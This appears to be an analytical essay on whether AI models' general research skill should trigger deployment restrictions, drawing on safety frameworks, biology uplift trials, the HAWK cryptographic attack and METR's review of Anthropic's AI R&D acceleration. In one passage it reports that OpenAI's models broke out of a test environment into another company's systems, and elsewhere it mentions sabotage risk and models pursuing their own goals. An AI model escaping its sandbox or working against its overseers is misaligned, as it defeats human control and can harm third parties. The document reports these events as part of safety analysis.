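# Should general scientific research ability trigger deployment restrictions on AI models?

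## What would it mean to restrict an AI model for being good at science?

Deployment restrictions are limits an AI developer places on who can use a model and what they can use it for. The developer may block certain requests, reserve some abilities for people it has vetted, or keep the model in-house. Most restrictions on the strongest models rest on evidence of a particular danger, such as tests suggesting that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

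A different proposal is to restrict a model because it is good at scientific research in general, regardless of its results on tests for particular dangers. The idea mattered little when models were poor researchers, but that has changed. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its Claude Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

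### Research ability, knowledge and hazard

General research ability means skill at the steps common to all sciences: forming hypotheses, planning experiments, analysing data, and finding and fixing errors. For example, a student tries to copy a stretch of DNA from a tomato plant, gets nothing, and asks a model why. The model first checks whether the control, a sample that should work every time, also failed. It did, so the tomato DNA is probably fine, and the likely cause is something both samples shared, such as a spoiled enzyme. The model suggests rerunning the control with fresh enzyme and changing nothing else.

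Very little of that reasoning is specific to tomatoes. It would work just as well for a battery that will not hold a charge or a virus that will not grow.

Knowing about a dangerous subject is different from being able to troubleshoot experiments. A model might accurately describe how a nerve agent acts on the body and still be useless to a student whose experiment has failed. A company can restrict knowledge by listing subjects and blocking them, but it can't restrict troubleshooting this way because the skill isn't tied to a particular subject.

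A hazard test evaluates whether a model helps with one specific kind of harm. In biology, hazard tests overlap with tests of research ability, although the two are distinct in principle. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety documentation for a life-science model, includes two troubleshooting tests in its section on biological and chemical risk, one of them on virology. OpenAI therefore already treats the ability to rescue a failed biological experiment as evidence of danger. A high score on the virology test presumably reflects both some knowledge of viruses and some skill that would have helped the student with the tomato, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

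### How a safety framework works

Developers publish their rules for restricting models in frontier safety frameworks, which link capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must take stated measures. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes this structure as an if-then commitment, under which a company whose model can do X must have protections Y in place, and will delay the model's release or even its further development until it does. Anthropic announced its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies.

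OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the steps. The company starts with a threat model, an account of how a model's ability could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets capability thresholds and runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached them. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. At High, the company must have safeguards against misuse before release and security against theft. At Critical, it must halt further development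 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level to a model for the first time, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes preliminary evidence in August that an unreleased model, Astra, might have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's models had also broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The main attraction of the if-then form is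 that a company decides what would count as too dangerous before it has a finished product it wants to sell. OpenAI had written this threshold in April 2025, well before it had a model that met it.

Evaluation is the weak point. Settling the biological question would involve asking amateurs to make and release a weapon, so nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky suggests harmless stand-ins, such as laboratory work of similar difficulty on a pathogen that does not spread between people, but these are slow and expensive. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, admitted that its preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and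 stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

So companies sometimes restrict a model because of a hazard when they have shown only that they cannot rule it out. This makes the usual practice more like a restriction based on general skill, but the two still differ, because Anthropic could name the harm it was worried about.

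The commitments have also loosened. Anthropic's original policy bound it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

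### Uplift, dual-use, classifiers and fallbacks

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collects some results in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In one study, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did laboratory work themselves, AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

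Any measure of uplift needs a baseline. Marginal risk, a related term, is the risk a model adds beyond that from tools people already have, and companies disagree about which tools to count. For its novice threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives, as an example of a baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that matches its competitors adds almost nothing to what people have today but a great deal to what they had in 2021, so the choice of baseline can decide the result.

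Dual-use abilities can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Someone reading only their laboratory notes might have struggled to tell whether they were developing a medicine or a poison. General research ability is an extreme case because almost any scientific project, good or bad, draws on it.

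Companies enforce many of their restrictions with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block some of them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers at Fable 5's launch checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. The system either refused them or sent them to a less capable model, called a fallback. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model; by August Anthropic was using the newer Opus 5.

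Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Classifiers also depend on recognisable content in a request, such as a question about toxins. It is much less obvious what a classifier would detect if the aim were to withhold good experimental reasoning.

A company can make exceptions through trusted access, which gives vetted people or institutions abilities that it withholds from the public.

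### What sets off a restriction, and what it covers

Arguments about restricting models often conflate the trigger with the scope. The trigger is the finding about a model that leads to a restriction, and the scope is what the restriction withholds and from whom. A company can change one without changing the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, then narrowed the block to dual-use requests in August, while the concern about biological weapons stayed the same. Anthropic separately blocks a narrow set of tasks involved in building large language models.

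| | Scope: the whole model | Scope: one field | Scope: certain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: research ability** | OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model capable of fully automated AI research, until it has specified adequate safeguards (policy, 2025) | Limits on robotics or surveillance research, if companies adopted the extra thresholds that Karnofsky mentions for those fields (possible extension of a 2024 proposal) | Anthropic's block on some AI development tasks, such as designing chips for machine learning (in force, 2026) |
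| **Trigger: a specific hazard** | OpenAI's slowdown in training, partly because of Astra's possible Critical cyber ability (August 2026) | Anthropic's block on almost all biology in Fable 5 (June 2026) | Anthropic's narrower block on requests in areas such as virology and toxicology (August 2026) |

The dispute over general research ability is about the top row, where all three examples are imperfect because none is based on skill across the sciences as a whole. Two concern AI research, which companies treat as a danger in its own right because it could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability. The middle cell is the weakest example, since Karnofsky names the fields but does not say what a company should withhold. Anthropic has a broader written threshold, covering models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy,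 robotics and weapons development, but for now it evaluates models only on AI research.

People also argue about the bottom row, but mostly about scope. A biologist who complains that Fable 5 will not discuss an ordinary protein is objecting to how broad a restriction is, and could consistently think that general research ability is a good trigger. Someone who wants a general trigger may also want it to lead to only a mild restriction.

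The difference between the rows also shrinks as the hazards become more advanced. Inventing a new weapon takes research, whereas a novice copying a known one mostly needs instruction. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons therefore requires that the model be able to substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that could do this would almost certainly be a very good scientist. The threshold still belongs in the bottom row because evaluators have to connect that skill to weapons.

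### The main positions

There are four main views on what a developer should do with a finding that a model is very good at research.

- The developer should restrict the model once its general research ability passes a set level, even if every hazard test comes back clean.
- The developer should restrict the model only when evidence connects it to a specific harm.
- The developer should treat general research ability as an early warning, a reason to test harder and prepare safeguards sooner, without taking anything away from users yet.
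- The developer should use general research ability to sort users into access tiers, with the strongest abilities going only to people it has vetted.

Musheno argues that restrictions should require a shown hazard, because "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." In this view, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, and safeguards should protect that particular obstacle. OpenAI's rules are similar. Before it sets thresholds for an ability, the company must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm and measure the ability in a way that tracks the harm. The harm must also be newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. General research ability does not easily meet the causal pathway requirement, because it could contribute to so many harms that no single one stands out.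 It would fit better on OpenAI's second list, of abilities that the company studies but has not yet set thresholds for.

Karnofsky comes closest to the early-warning view, although he starts from AI research. He expects models to become good at it before research in general, because developers are training for it, experiments give quick feedback, and the work needs little physical presence. A model that could automate AI research would therefore be a sign that similar ability in other fields was coming. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

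Access tiers already exist for biology. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards on several of its models, and OpenAI lists trust-based access among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6. Both programmes respond to a biological hazard, so tiers based on general research ability would go further.

The view that general skill alone should trigger restrictions is the hardest of the four to justify, because the developer would withhold something useful without being able to name the harm it was preventing. This view makes sense only if research ability can be dangerous in ways that hazard tests miss.

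## Why might research skill be dangerous when no hazard test has been failed?

Evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. They imagine a route to harm, such as an amateur copying a known pathogen, and test whether the model helps with steps along it. A model could fail to help with any of the routes they imagined and still help someone find a different one.

The precautionary case for restricting such a model has four steps:

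1. Hazard tests cover only the routes to harm that their authors anticipated.
2. New threats come out of research, so some of them will follow routes that nobody anticipated.
3. A shortage of expert researchers has limited past weapons programmes.
4. A model that can do those experts' work removes the limit, even for weapons that nobody has thought to test for.

Biosecurity specialists already accept something like step 1. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advise evaluators to test what a model can do rather than whether it helps with listed pathogens. They argue that lists can create a false sense of security and that nobody can predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. But the abilities they want to test are still specific to dangerous biology, and they recommend "a scalpel rather than an ax." Their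 advice supports broader hazard tests but does not extend to restricting a model for being good at science.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. A German chemist looking for better insecticides discovered the first nerve agent in 1936, and nobody could have put it on a list of weapons beforehand. The claims about expertise are more contentious.

### Why a general skill can matter more than one fact

A group attempting a dangerous project usually has to get through several stages. Suppose there are five, the chance of success at each is 30%, and success at one doesn't change the odds at the others. The chance of finishing the project is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how improvements combine.

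A model that supplies one missing fact might raise the chance of success at a single stage to 0.5, making the whole project 1.7 times as likely to succeed. A model that is good at planning experiments and finding errors might raise all five stages to 0.5, making the project about 13 times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who tested the stages separately would see only a 1.7-fold improvement in each, and might judge each one too small to worry about.

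| What the model changes | Chance of finishing | Compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24% | Same |
| One stage rises to 0.5 | 0.41% | 1.7 times |
| All five stages rise to 0.5 | 3.1% | 13 times |
| Four stages rise to 0.5, but one depends on materials and stays at 0.3 | 1.9% | 7.7 times |
| All five rise to 0.5, but the same groups pass every stage | 50%, up from 30% | 1.7 times |

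The factor of 13 assumes that the stages are independent, and they probably aren't, because the same people attempt all of them. In the extreme case, 30% of groups can pass every stage without help and the rest fail every stage. Help with one stage then doesn't change the success rate, because the groups that benefit still fail the other four. Help with all five raises it only from 30% to 50%, so general skill is still more useful than a single fact, but by a much smaller margin.

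Government controls on materials can weaken the argument further. If one stage requires a controlled material, good advice may not help much. A group with a 1% chance of obtaining the material has at most a 1% chance of finishing, however capable its model is.

The calculations also assume only one attempt at each stage. A group that could make three independent attempts at each would complete every stage about 12% of the time without AI, and 51% of the time if a model raised the chance of success on each attempt to 50%. Compared with a group that gets one attempt per stage, a patient, well-funded group therefore sees a smaller relative increase in its chance of success but a much larger absolute one.

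### A threshold based on replacing experts

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons already assumes that a lack of expertise holds weapons programmes back, since a model meets it by being able to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic, like OpenAI, worries about beginners making known weapons. For novel weapons, its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 describes a team that is already capable, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

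The team would have to be able to go from designing a weapon to deploying it with the model's help, and the weapon would have to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The definition lists no pathogens or chemicals, so Anthropic is defining a hazard largely by research ability.

Anthropic's planned response is narrower than its definition. It intends to extend its existing safeguards, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and security controls, to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It also plans to identify the most concerning routes and share them with policymakers. Anthropic therefore still has to guess the routes in advance, and the precautionary argument starts from the weakness of such guesses. Restricting the whole model would avoid the guess, but it would also withhold help with a great deal of ordinary science.

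### The attack on HAWK

It is easier in cryptography than in weapons research to check whether a model can stand in for a scarce specialist. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much faster way to attack it.

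The model surveyed the literature, reasoned about the mathematics, ran computational experiments and checked its own result. Several copies worked in parallel, and after one rejected the central idea too early, another found a way to make it work. This took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project-management advice. For HAWK's smallest key size, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

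The same kind of work could help a forger if it targeted a signature scheme in everyday use. But nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it in July. The designers then withdrew HAWK from the standards process, which exists to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. A restriction strong enough to prevent the attack would also have kept Anthropic from warning them.

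HAWK's designers are less sure that the model replaced an expert. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), designer Leo Ducas points out that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. A human also reached similar results later the same week. The HAWK result is therefore better evidence that a model can finish experts' work cheaply than that it can do the work without them.

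HAWK is also an imperfect example of a danger that hazard tests miss, because Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost any software. But those flaws were programmers' mistakes, while the weakness in HAWK was in the mathematics. An evaluator who tested the model only on buggy code would not have learned that it could find a mathematical weakness.

Checking the answer may itself be a bottleneck. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. The model took a week to find the other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A weapons team with no specialist would have similar trouble checking an answer, and couldn't do it by running code.

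### Tacit knowledge in past weapons programmes

Biology is messier than mathematics, and much of a biologist's expertise is never written down. This tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to explain. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the objection that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, so a model can't learn them by reading the entire internet.

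Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have studied past biological weapons programmes, argue that the need for tacit knowledge limited even well-funded ones. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, but it couldn't just send written instructions from one site to another. A new facility needed experienced staff from older ones, and still took years to get production working. Secrecy made this worse by keeping scientists from learning from one another.

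Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame for failures like these on management and organisation rather than missing information.

This history supports the claim that expertise was a bottleneck, but it casts some doubt on whether a model could remove it, because written instructions didn't work.

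*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), a reply published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, objects that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Following a protocol reliably takes weeks to months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years. The paper also points out that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, compete to engineer biological systems in a contest called iGEM.

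If this is right, a good AI scientist might supply the skills that take longest to learn. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure mostly takes judgement, which an adviser can put into words. Before the current models existed, Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier.

The reply is weaker against the point about organisations, because no model can make a paranoid leader trust his staff. A model might let a smaller group do the work, with fewer people to recruit and keep quiet, but that is speculation. Jia and her colleagues also show only that people can learn the manual skills, not whether models have the judgement.

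The evidence on this is mixed. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next step. It then scored each agent's choice against the laboratory's decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 40% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

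A model this weak at choosing experiments is a poor substitute for a leading specialist, although the experiment a laboratory actually chose isn't always the only sensible one. But Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints were enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. The recent PhDs in Anthropic's threshold could often provide such a hint, while a complete beginner couldn't.

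### Trials with novices

Models do much better on written tests than at helping beginners with laboratory work. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. That summer Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial to test whether such ability would help novices in a laboratory.

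In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and could try each task as often as they liked.

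The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on this measure. People with AI did have higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

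So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest designing such trials around the smallest improvement that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The whole plausible range is below fivefold, so by that standard the result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025.

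The trial also showed no sign of the compounding in the five-stage example. The estimated improvement in finishing all three core tasks was about 1.3-fold, no larger than for a typical single task, but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out compounding.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found a cause besides the novices' lack of practical skill, which is the obvious explanation and the one the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. The evidence came from transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, so bench work looked like the obstacle.

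But many of the 56 had also requested and used wrong pieces. Only 29 people began lab work with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 people who requested any materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but they base this on checking the models' advice, not on a new laboratory trial.

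Results for work on paper or on a computer are also uneven. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied biology novices, 10 from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training and programming experience. Participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

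Amazon's researchers got a weaker result when they asked people with a little relevant coursework to plan attacks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared plans that participants wrote with and without a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. Some of the AI-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

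### Novices may be the wrong people to test

The precautionary argument is mainly about new weapons, and a beginner repeating an established procedure is a poor proxy for a team trying to invent a weapon. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more than help to novices and will arrive sooner. Experts ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, which would have prevented some of the failures in Active Site's trial.

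*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The experts saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Skilled people evidently seek AI's help too, since Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report included researchers who wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses.

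Researchers could test the precautionary argument more directly by giving experienced biologists a harmless but unfamiliar research problem, letting half of them use a late-2026 model, and comparing how many in each group solve it. Nobody seems to have published such a trial. If the group with the model did much better, that would support the claim that models can replace scarce specialists, although the marginal risk of any one model would still depend on the capabilities of other available models.

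## Have AI companies already restricted models for research skill?

AI companies have restricted models for research skill in one field, AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have capability thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems do or greatly speed up the work of building better ones. A model can reach these thresholds without helping anyone make a weapon or break into a network.

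So far, though, these thresholds have mainly affected security, monitoring and reporting. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, and released a new model at almost the same time. The clearest case of a company withholding research help from the public is Anthropic's block on some kinds of AI development work in Fable 5, which is a separate and much smaller measure.

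### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains," covers AI as well as fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, because fast progress there could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Under a literal reading, a model that dramatically sped up the best energy laboratories would meet the threshold, even if it was useless to a terrorist. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to a trigger based on research ability across the sciences.

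Anthropic evaluates models' research skill only in AI for now, partly because models are probably strong at AI research and it is easier to assess than other fields. Its other reason is that faster AI progress could bring on every other danger in its policy, but this doesn't apply to most sciences.

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing more of the research.

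OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman AI researcher, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes between a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster and one that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

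| Company and level | What meets the threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (July 2026) | Models could replace its whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Ambitious security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests, externally reviewed reports |
| **OpenAI, High** (April 2025) | Help equal to a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | Stronger security |
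| **OpenAI, Critical** (April 2025) | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| **Google DeepMind, acceleration** (September 2025) | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Stronger security |
| **Google DeepMind, automation** (September 2025) | A model could do the work of any Google AI research team | Stronger security still |

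Most of these responses make sense if the worry is who controls the model and how the company uses it internally. Someone who stole a model capable of automating AI research could use it to start a research programme. The developer could also lose track of what its own systems were doing, so Google DeepMind planned safety reviews before using such models widely inside the company as well as before releasing them.

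OpenAI's Critical level is the only one that would make a company stop. It is also much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold, because it requires five times the earlier pace instead of two. A company could therefore spend a long time above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's.

### Doubling the rate of progress

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "double the rate of progress" meant progress in AI systems' overall capabilities, after readers pointed out that an earlier version could have referred to researchers' productivity.

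Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two. In its example, a developer triples its computing power in a year and also finds algorithms that get three times as much out of each unit of computing, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a developer that had doubled its rate of progress would make that gain in one year.

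The new pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI was contributing much. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

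A doubling of progress requires far more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Progress comes from computing power as well as algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. In Anthropic's example, computing power still triples, so an 81-fold gain needs algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year. At the old pace that would have taken three years. Cotra's own assumptions give an acceleration of about two to three times.
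2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought, and experiments use scarce computing power. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration in algorithms, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labour needed to keep up the pace might be about ten times the old level.

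Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. It depends on a deliberately simple model, and if experiments matter more than assumed, more labour would be required. But the estimate is close to the twelvefold benefit that Anthropic's staff informally reported from their internal models.

If Cotra is roughly right, models could multiply the work of the company's researchers several times over before the company's overall rate of progress doubled, so this kind of threshold would take effect late. A threshold based directly on the models' skill would have taken effect earlier, but crossing it would have been weaker evidence that the skill was making a difference.

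### How Anthropic approached the threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an older threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was already becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it was dealing with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It did much of this anyway, because it had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models.

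METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

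By August, Anthropic's best tests based on set tasks had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low," though with noticeably less conviction, according to a commentary on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic published one version of the August report and gave METR a fuller private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two.

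METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Calling that "less than two" is accurate, but it gives readers a poor idea of how close the company was to its own threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

The disagreement was fairly narrow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an "early warning threshold," though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

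METR's wording matters because a company that treats a threshold as an early warning can cross it while the danger is still low and use the time to prepare. If crossing it automatically meant withholding the model, the same finding would have kept the model from users even though both the company and its reviewers thought the risk was low.

### METR's estimate

METR published the review on November 5 alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, starting in mid-August. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company let it use its models for free.

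The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had grown since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
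|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Small differences between these numbers have large effects because progress compounds. If the index tracks the kind of gain in Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.4 would turn a ninefold yearly gain into about a 22-fold gain, and a pace of 1.9 would turn it into about a 65-fold gain.

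METR offered two possible explanations for the lower estimate when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It also matters whether unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that recent models Anthropic had kept in-house make that explanation untenable. If so, people outside a company will tend to notice this kind of acceleration late.

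METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and that AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI's contribution alone would not double the pace, but it would still satisfy Anthropic's test, which only requires that a doubling be plausibly due in large part to automation.

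METR found that models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that they might soon. So Anthropic was approaching the threshold by using AI to speed up research, well before AI could replace its staff.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion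 about it.

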